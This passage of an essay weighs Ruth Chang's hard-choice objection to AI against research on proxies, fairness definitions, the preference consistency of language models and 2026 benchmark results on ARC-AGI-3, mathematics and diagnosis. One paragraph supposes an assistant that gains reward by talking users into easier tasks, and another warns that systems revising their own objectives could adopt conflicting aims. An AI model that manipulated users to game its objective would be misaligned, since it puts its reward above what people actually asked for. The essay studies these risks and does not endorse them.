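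The objection doesn't depend on parity, since Raz and Broome also deny that hard choices have a single correct ranking. Its weak point is the inference from how developers train a system to how the finished system compares options. But Chang also has a complaint about numbers that applies to easy choices.

### Measurable stand-ins

In the talk that Cheng wrote up, Chang accused AI designers of using measurable stand-ins, or *proxies*, for things that matter. For example, a company can't directly measure who is best for a job, so it has a program look for CVs like those of its current staff. The program then marks down good applicants who don't resemble them.

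Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a more serious case in the journal Science in 2019. American health systems used a program to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically qualified people for extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. More compute might have improved the predictions of cost, but it would not have corrected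 the mistake of predicting cost instead of illness.

A better proxy can help. In the same study, the bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the program's maker to predict a mixture of health and cost. Chang makes the stronger claim that proxies are bound to fail across a wide range of circumstances. She wants developers to build small, specialised systems that process facts about value directly. It isn't clear how a system could do this without relying on something measurable, since even a human interviewer has only a CV, some references and a conversation to go on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a partial answer. Language models may have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful", so developers might not have to reduce helpfulness to a simple measurement.

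Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists made a similar complaint in September 2026, in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy worked better when only people proved theorems, because finding a hard proof usually meant understanding a good deal. A machine can produce a correct proof that teaches people very little. Proofs also provide the kind of scalable objective that Amodei's hypothesis requires, because a computer can check them, but nobody has an automatic check for understanding. The medallists clearly rank understanding above a list of solved problems, so their complaint is about a poor proxy rather than a hard choice.

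### Forced rankings

Chang also charges that designers force a ranking on options that don't have one. She describes developers who give each criterion a weight, look at a sample of results and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose software adds up weighted penalties relating to safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy, then takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers tune the weights in tests, and Wang observes that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

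Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, disputes what Sutton calls the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Goodman argues that the hypothesis fails for hard choices because no single scale represents them. He concludes that even if the AI company DeepMind achieved its aim of solving intelligence, it could not use that intelligence to solve everything else.

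His main example is fairness. A company that wants its hiring program to be fair to men and women has to define fairness mathematically, and researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several appealing definitions are incompatible in nearly all cases. This invented example shows how two of them can conflict.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
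| Suited to the job | 50 | 32 |
| Recommended by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended and suited | 40 | 16 |
| Share of those recommended who are suited | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those suited whom the program recommends | 80% | 50% |

The program is fair in that a recommendation means the same for both groups, but unfair in that a suited woman is much more likely to be recommended than a suited man. Suppose the company wants to include ten more of the suited men, and the program can't tell the remaining 80 men apart. Only one in five of them is suited, so it would have to recommend about fifty more. Then only 26 of the 70 recommended men, or 37%, would be suited.

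Goodman thinks that certain definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The mathematics shows only that a company can't satisfy every definition. One definition might still be better for hiring and another for medical screening, because mistakes have different consequences in each. Goodman also cites the continuing disagreement about fairness among reasonable people, but they might keep disagreeing even if the question were merely difficult.

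He is right, however, that someone has to choose a definition before training starts, because the objective function depends on it. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as a safe system, and that developers need to deliberate with the people the system affects.

### Training is not the same as choosing

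Goodman treats utility functions, reward functions and objective functions as interchangeable for his purposes, and the general objection to AI relies on this. But an objective function is used to train a system, and it need not rank the options a user asks about later.

Suppose trainers show a system many pairs of careers. It earns a point for naming the better career when there is one, and a point for answering "neither is better, and they aren't equal" when that is true. The objective function ranks the system's *answers*, which is reasonable because a correct answer is better than an incorrect one. But a system that learned to score well would leave some pairs of careers unranked.

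The trainers would still need correctly labelled examples, and Wang doubts that anyone could collect enough. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, an observer can't tell whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it after long thought. Wang adds that few people have a clear concept of incommensurability, and that a panel of experts who did would not represent the public. These are serious practical problems, but trainers could avoid some of them by asking the small-improvement question in everyday terms. Someone who can't decide between two cities can say whether a hotel voucher for one of them would decide it, even if they have never heard the word "incommensurable".

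Wang also criticises both Chang and Goodman for saying nothing about advanced language models, although Goodman wrote before ChatGPT appeared. If a user asks such a model about a hard choice, it will probably describe the choice as hard and explain what favours each side. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and has no stake in the wine or the architecture. Wang's objection matters if the question is whether the model really chooses anything, but much less to someone who only wants a program that doesn't invent a ranking.

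### Ways to leave options unranked

Engineers can also build the comparison so that it leaves some options unranked against each other. The table shows scores for four invented applicants for a research job, combined using three weightings of originality and reliability.

| Applicant | Originality | Reliability | 40:60 | 50:50 | 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Ana with one more good paper | 9.2 | 4 | 6.08 | 6.6 | 7.12 |
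| Ben | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Cal | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dee | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

A program that weights the two qualities equally gives Ana and Ben the same score, so one more good paper puts Ana ahead. A weighted total, like any single scale, can't represent a choice that stays open after one option improves slightly.

Another program might keep the two scores separate and remove an applicant only if someone else is at least as good on both and better on one. It removes Cal, because Ben beats him on both. The applicants who remain form the *Pareto set*. Wang points out that this method doesn't show whether two options in the set are equal, incommensurable, or plainly better and worse. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be in a Pareto set, since the cake offers something that preventing the Holocaust does not. Here, Dee is very unreliable,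 but she stays in the set because she is slightly more original than Ana.

The third method uses a set of utility functions, one for each reasonable way of weighting the qualities, and ranks one applicant above another only if the first scores higher on all of them. Ana beats Dee on all three weightings, so Dee is ruled out. Ana and Ben each win on one weighting and tie on the third. With her extra paper, Ana wins on two, but Ben still wins when reliability counts for more, so the small improvement isn't enough to rank her above Ben.

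Wang suggests building AI agents from several reward models with slightly different weights. If the models disagree, the agent identifies the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking. Wang offers the design as a concept to explore and has not tested it. The design also weakens Wang's broader claim that agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, because every model in the group is an optimiser and only the rule for combining them is different.

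The method has two limits. Someone has to decide which weightings are reasonable, and that choice creates a sharp boundary. With the three weightings in the table, Ana beats Ben outright once her reliability passes 5⅓, which is no more believable than an exact salary at which law overtakes music. The method also can't tell parity from vagueness, because reward models that disagree look just like Broome's sharpenings. This matters to Chang, who objects to flipping a coin in cases of parity but not vagueness. The distinction matters less for a program that only has to detect when to consult someone.

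Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe other formats that allow gaps in a ranking, such as rewards with several components and utilities that cover a range instead of a single value. They also think gaps could make AI safer. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for an easy task and 4 for a hard one, and maximises its total across tasks. It gains 6 points if it can talk a user into asking for the easy task instead of the hard one. An assistant that ranked outcomes within each sequence of tasks but not between sequences would have no such incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

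### What language models do when they choose

Experiments on language models can test whether training by optimisation produces a system that ranks all its options. Their results differ, partly because some researchers allowed the models only two answers.

The best evidence for a complete ranking comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which they would prefer from pairs of these descriptions, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate for the largest models was below 1%.

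These models were clearly not answering at random. But the experiment couldn't detect a gap in their preferences, because it didn't let the models answer that neither option was better. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but people forced to choose between two careers may also be decisive without thinking either one is better.

Many models decline to pick an option when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, they gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this may be caution learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different types of source and let them reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most still chose one answer in most cases.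 All 13 ranked the types of source without cycles, and 11 gave the same ranking as when forced to choose. These findings are compatible because some sources are more reliable than others, while a moral question may have no best answer.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test close to the small-improvement argument. If a model chooses A over B, it should normally also choose an improved A over B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in which one valuable feature gradually increases. Models chose between each ladder statement and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and comparison statement if its rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next.

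The pass rate across 16 model versions averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when comparing two steps on the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, as the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
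| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Within this family, using more compute for reasoning helped more than using a larger model. The test is strict enough that a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and most results rose overall. Still, the findings cast doubt on the idea that models become consistent simply by getting larger.

The failures are not good evidence of parity either. If a statement is on a par with several steps of a ladder, improving the ladder statement may make no difference, but it shouldn't make a model less likely to choose it. A model that picked arbitrarily between options on a par could produce such drops by chance. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose the same way almost every time, which seems to count against arbitrary picking. But they used a setting that makes a model's answers highly repeatable, so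 an arbitrary choice could look like a firm one.

Another explanation is that a model contains several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, an OpenAI model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all cases, the researchers could rule out a single ranking with random errors. They then assumed that each answer came from one of up to five rankings. On pairs they had held back, this approach usually predicted the models' choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the greatest improvement for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

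This is similar to Wang's group of reward models, except that each answer from the language model in effect uses only one ranking and doesn't show the disagreement. A user who asks once will see a confident answer and won't know that another attempt might reverse it.

But several rankings don't necessarily mean several values. City populations have correct answers, yet the choices of four of the seven models still didn't fit a single ranking. One model's main ranking placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, forty-first out of 50, while two of its other rankings placed it third. Those differences reflect confusion about Denver's population, and some of the disagreement over moral dilemmas may also be confusion.

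*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related weakness in problems such as matching people to places. Models often chose a solution that met a different standard from their stated one, and did so more often when people's preferences were incomplete or contained ties. With incomplete preferences, models tended to maximise the number of matches, which is easy to count, whatever standard they had stated.

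None of these experiments tests directly for parity. A researcher could ask a model whether A is better, B is better, they are equal or none of these is true, then improve A slightly and ask again. If the model chose "equal" both times but ranked the improved A above the original, its answers would contradict each other. If it chose "none of these" both times, its answers would be consistent with either parity or incomparability.

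### Handing the choice to people

Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and wait for a person to decide. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project to build simplified versions of such systems. In hiring, for example, a program would flag a hard choice to the committee, whose members would say what mattered most to them. Their answer would settle the case and change how the program worked in future. Her team is also developing an app that uses a language model to help people consider the values at stake in a personal choice and what they might commit to.

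Handing hard choices to a person suits hiring better than driving. Wang points out that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Chang also counts choosing between cereal and a doughnut as a hard choice, but few people want their software to ask them what to have for breakfast. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether we delegate a choice should depend on its structure, not its stakes, but the breakfast example suggests that the stakes should count too.

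People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. The policies differed in total deaths, how unequal access was between regions, and how far livers had to travel. The researchers ruled out any policy that was worse than another on every count and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once they have chosen, a program can rank the patients as soon as a liver becomes available. A carmaker or a regulator could make a similar choice about risk before any car is on the road.

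In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, Chang uses an example about parents to explain why people should be involved even when neither option is better. Parents might choose their child's career, spouse and city, and none of the choices need be bad. But a child who always went along with them would live the life their parents wanted and give up some agency. This is a persuasive reason not to let software make every important choice in a life. It is less persuasive for a single choice, because Chang accepts that people may rationally drift into one of two options on a par, and letting a program choose a dessert is drifting of this kind.

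In October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised its public guidance on model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of its detailed style guidance to leave more room for judgement, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Chang, by contrast, wants machines to stop when the reasons don't settle a choice, even if the instructions are clear. The value of human agency could give a model grounds to leave such a choice to the user. But naming five values doesn't determine what a model should do when, say, honesty and care conflict, and OpenAI is still exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

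### Predicting a commitment and making one

Chang's claim that machines can never replicate commitment could mean that a machine can't commit on a person's behalf or that it can't make a commitment of its own.

Chang is right that a machine can't commit on a person's behalf, because even a perfect prediction that someone will commit to a life with Harry doesn't give them the reason that committing would create. A friend who knows them well can't commit for them either, so this limit isn't specific to machines. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) makes a similar point against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that AI should learn people's values by observing what they do. She replies that people create some of their values by choosing, and that these commitments are internal, so behaviour won't reveal exactly what they are. A machine could still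 learn something from later behaviour, such as years of turning down jobs in other cities to stay with Harry, but before the choice there is no commitment to observe.

Showing that a machine could never commit for itself takes a different argument. Suppose the hiring program, undecided between Ana and Ben, settles on the 60:40 weighting, hires Ana, and keeps that weighting for later decisions. It has changed its priorities and now acts on them. Wang says that no known AI can revise its objectives as people do. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang treats this as a fact about current technology and thinks it is too early to say that machines can never be as autonomous as people. Evolution and upbringing also shaped how people revise their aims. Wang replies that people don't usually revise them to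 serve a higher authority, but that difference is about who is in charge, and a designer could change it.

Chang could answer that storing a new weighting isn't the same as putting one's will behind an option. The dispute would then be about whether a machine could have a will. If everything a human mind does is computation, then committing is too, and some machine could in principle do it. To defend "never", Chang would need a separate argument that a will requires more than the right computations, like Searle's about understanding. Parity and the small-improvement argument don't provide one, because they concern how options compare.

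Even if a machine could commit, people might not want it to. Wang warns that a system that can change its objectives to resolve a hard choice could adopt aims that conflict with ours, and its decisions might become harder to interpret. But sometimes there may be no time to consult a person, and flipping a coin seems wrong. Wang adds that if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to resolve those choices themselves, because random selection breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does.

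## How far the measured gap has closed by late 2026

Researchers measured two of the three gaps, in task performance and in efficiency of learning, many times in 2026. Test scores do not measure the third, Chang's gap in the capacity to commit. The most useful measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March. The games test the ability to pick up a new skill from little experience, which François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, thinks language models lack. The foundation states on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence", so it had no reason to design a test that would favor large models.

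### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, the option to click a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help.

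According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games' designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games require only basic ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. A program that presses keys at random should almost never win, except on the easy opening levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Thinking between moves costs nothing. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is

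(h/a)²

with a little extra credit, up to a cap, for beating the human figure. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person therefore gets 25%. Testers stop a run when it reaches five times the human figure, at which point finishing would earn only 4%. Later levels also count for more. In this invented game with five levels, the AI finishes four of them and still scores only 29%.

| Level | Weight | Person's actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
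|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4.42, or 29% of 15 |

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Games that didn't meet this standard were dropped. Most people would fail some of the games that were kept, and OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public ones. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person achieves, and whether a machine has reached "human level" on this test depends on which humans it is compared with.

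### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the games, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Less than two months later, its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and task format. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses the memory features the developer built for its model.

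*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% using its provider's features, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
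| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

All of these scores come from games that the foundation keeps hidden. It published 25 games as a demonstration and held back 110, which are harder and deliberately different from the published ones. It uses half of the hidden games to test companies' models and the other half for its own competition.

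Progress was less even than the table suggests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on the games of 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, in October and 2.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November. Inkling had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the older test made of static puzzles. Bakshi had used low scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that models' abilities were narrow, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on it. But the small models' results suggest that skill at the puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to the games.

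The foundation's competition limited entrants' hardware and barred internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. It ran a compressed open model, which tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved its confirmed rules, failed guesses and reusable programs in files. This result counts against the view that only the largest models can do well at these games. Size may still matter, though, because the entry needed a lot of design work by people and Astra did not.

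### The model or the harness

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's first report left this out.

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

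OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. The new score was fairly close to the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester.

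ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without special settings keeps comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to use one for ranking models, but a weaker reason to use one for comparing models with people, since the people in the foundation's tests could remember what they had been thinking. The foundation has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

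The model and the harness both contributed a great deal. Switching from Sol to Astra with the standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, so better memory features can't explain that gain. Giving Astra its provider's features at the same reasoning effort raised its score to 98.6%. The features alone weren't enough for Sol, even on the easier public games.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort are more awkward for the scaling hypothesis.

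| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly helped. But Astra did far better with its memory features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On runs solved with both harnesses, the memory features also cut token use by 49%. This gain from ordinary engineering is further evidence against Amodei's claim that clever techniques matter very little, although the features would have been little use without a capable model.

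It is unclear how much of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate their effects.

Some harnesses do much more than provide memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without changing any model's parameters, they reached 99% with two of Anthropic's models and 95% with Sol. On any game that scored below 80, they ran a second model, or the same one with more effort, and kept the better result. So by July, existing models could do nearly everything the public games required if people gave them a good method.

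The designers of such a harness can study the public games and tailor it to them. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem by releasing a "harness" that scores 100% on those games by replaying human players' moves. In another of its tests, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that the score from a specially built harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

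Astra needed less of this help. When researchers gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Zeng and colleagues had to impose that method on earlier models. Even with the standard harness, which provides no tools, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One entry was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1.

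A harness is also a computation, so the computational view of intelligence does not depend on where the model ends and the harness begins. But the distinction matters for the scaling hypothesis, which credits progress to known learning methods and compute. ARC Prize expects the best ideas for harnesses to end up inside models, as happened when OpenAI turned other researchers' work on written reasoning into o1. If that continues, it will become harder to tell whether a new ability came from scale or from someone's idea about how to use it.

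### Learning a game and learning a job

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from machines, because even an AI that could finish the games would need much more exploration. Astra, at maximum effort and with its memory features, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has surpassed people by this measure.

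This is progress on the second gap, efficiency of learning, and it supports Amodei's claim that a trained model learns well within its context. It also weighs against Sutton's objection that language models don't learn from the results of their actions. Astra tried an action and changed its plan based on the result, without any change to its parameters.

But the score counts only what a player does inside the game. Intelligence by Chollet's definition also depends on what a learner knew beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any person. The games were designed to make most of that knowledge useless, but Astra could use its programming and planning skills in any of them. Its advantage in actions therefore doesn't show whether it learns from as little data as a person does over a lifetime.

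The run that scored 99.9% was also expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This result does not bring Sutton's hope of a powerful mind that runs on 20 watts any closer.

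Each ARC-AGI-3 game also lasts minutes or hours, and its rules stay the same, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a system can get better at a job over months. ARC Prize warns that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but the player only has to discover a goal that a designer has already chosen. Doing so involves no commitment in Chang's sense, so it is not evidence about the third gap.

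### Problems with answers that people can check

The most striking evidence about task performance comes from mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that this can happen without an outside force. Their work relied heavily on AI, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Faisal adds that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how primes are distributed.

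On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns two similar quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant of larger tables, but the proofs show that there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the result doesn't settle P ≠ NP.

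These results close the first gap for work that many people regarded as the height of human reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about efficiency. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a combined century or so. Sutton recommends this sort of search in his "bitter lesson", and it succeeds in mathematics because a checker can reject every failed attempt.

People also contributed in ways that don't show in the proofs. They chose the problems, which were already famous and precisely stated. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the successful method for the first Navier–Stokes result after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still completed an extremely hard proof, but someone else had the idea that made it possible. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 makes a similar distinction.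 According to Faisal, it accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them, and it plans a new test, ARC-AGI-4, for tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Because the comparison is with a specified group of people, it meets the objection that "human level" has no clear meaning.

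| Cases | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The difference was larger on the very hard cases partly because the AI had wide knowledge and the doctors were not specialists in the disease concerned. A team of the right specialists would probably have done better than 36%. The emergency cases are therefore the fairer comparison, and the AI was well ahead on those too.

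Each case had a known diagnosis, so the researchers could mark the answers. But a choice of treatment may have no correct answer. For example, a drug that offers a longer life may be on a par with one that leaves the patient well enough to work.

### Judgement without an answer key

Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reported that two of three newer models scored near chance and the third scored below it.

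With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Tossing a coin for each pair would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. For the same reason, the lower scores in November don't show that newer models have worse judgement. But they do suggest that the gains in mathematics and puzzle games between August and November didn't come with a large improvement on this test.

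The hard-choice objection offers one explanation. Perhaps many of the proposals are on a par, so there is no better one for a model to find. The human score limits how much this can explain. Suppose that humans always agree with the experts when one proposal is better and agree half the time when neither is. To reach 77%, one proposal would have to be better in 54% of the pairs:

54% + ½ × 46% = 77%

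On these assumptions, nearly half the pairs could be hard choices in Chang's sense. But a model that guessed on those pairs and recognised the better proposal in the rest would also score 77%. Hard choices can therefore explain why nobody scores 100%, but not why models score lower than people.

Chang might reply that experts agree about some of the hard pairs because they have committed to the same research priorities, which a model doesn't share. That could be true, but a model doesn't need to share those priorities to predict them, and it might learn them from enough examples of what these experts preferred. The explanation would then again be a lack of training data. Repeating the small-improvement test with these experts and proposals would help separate the two explanations.

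A second experiment, which Anthropic ran on its own models, gave more encouraging results on research judgement. In November 2025, Claude chose a better next step in a research project than the human researcher 51% of the time, and a later model did so 64% of the time. Air Street Press takes these figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the choices came from difficult points in real research sessions.

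According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, the test used 129 moments after which the researcher took a wrong turn, and a judge compared the model's choice with the researcher's. Beating a person's worst decisions is easier than beating their typical ones, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Ted Moskovitz of Anthropic told Air Street Press that the company's Mythos model still has poorer research taste than an average researcher, "maybe at Anthropic". The rise from 51% to 64% is also uncertain with so few cases, though it is probably real.

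A shortage of training signal would explain the results of these two studies quite well. Developers can use the later events in a recorded research session to work out which steps were wasted and what the researcher should have done instead. They could use such records for training, though Anthropic hasn't said whether it does. The equivalent evidence for a research proposal may take years to arrive, and it never arrives if nobody funds the proposal.

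TNW describes another Anthropic experiment, in which nine AI agents worked on an AI safety problem with a measurable result. They recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. But according to jc-aiwiki, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' solution didn't carry over to full-scale systems.

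The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had predicted a pattern like this. They say today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if the models know enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Proofs and diagnoses meet both conditions, while research proposals meet only the first. Amodei expects skills to spread from checkable tasks to the others. TASTE is some evidence against that, but the study is too small to rule it out.

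So far, the difference between these results is a reason to doubt one of Amodei's forecasts, but not to accept Chang's view, because her argument for parity does not depend on models being bad judges.

### Leaked answers and unseen problems

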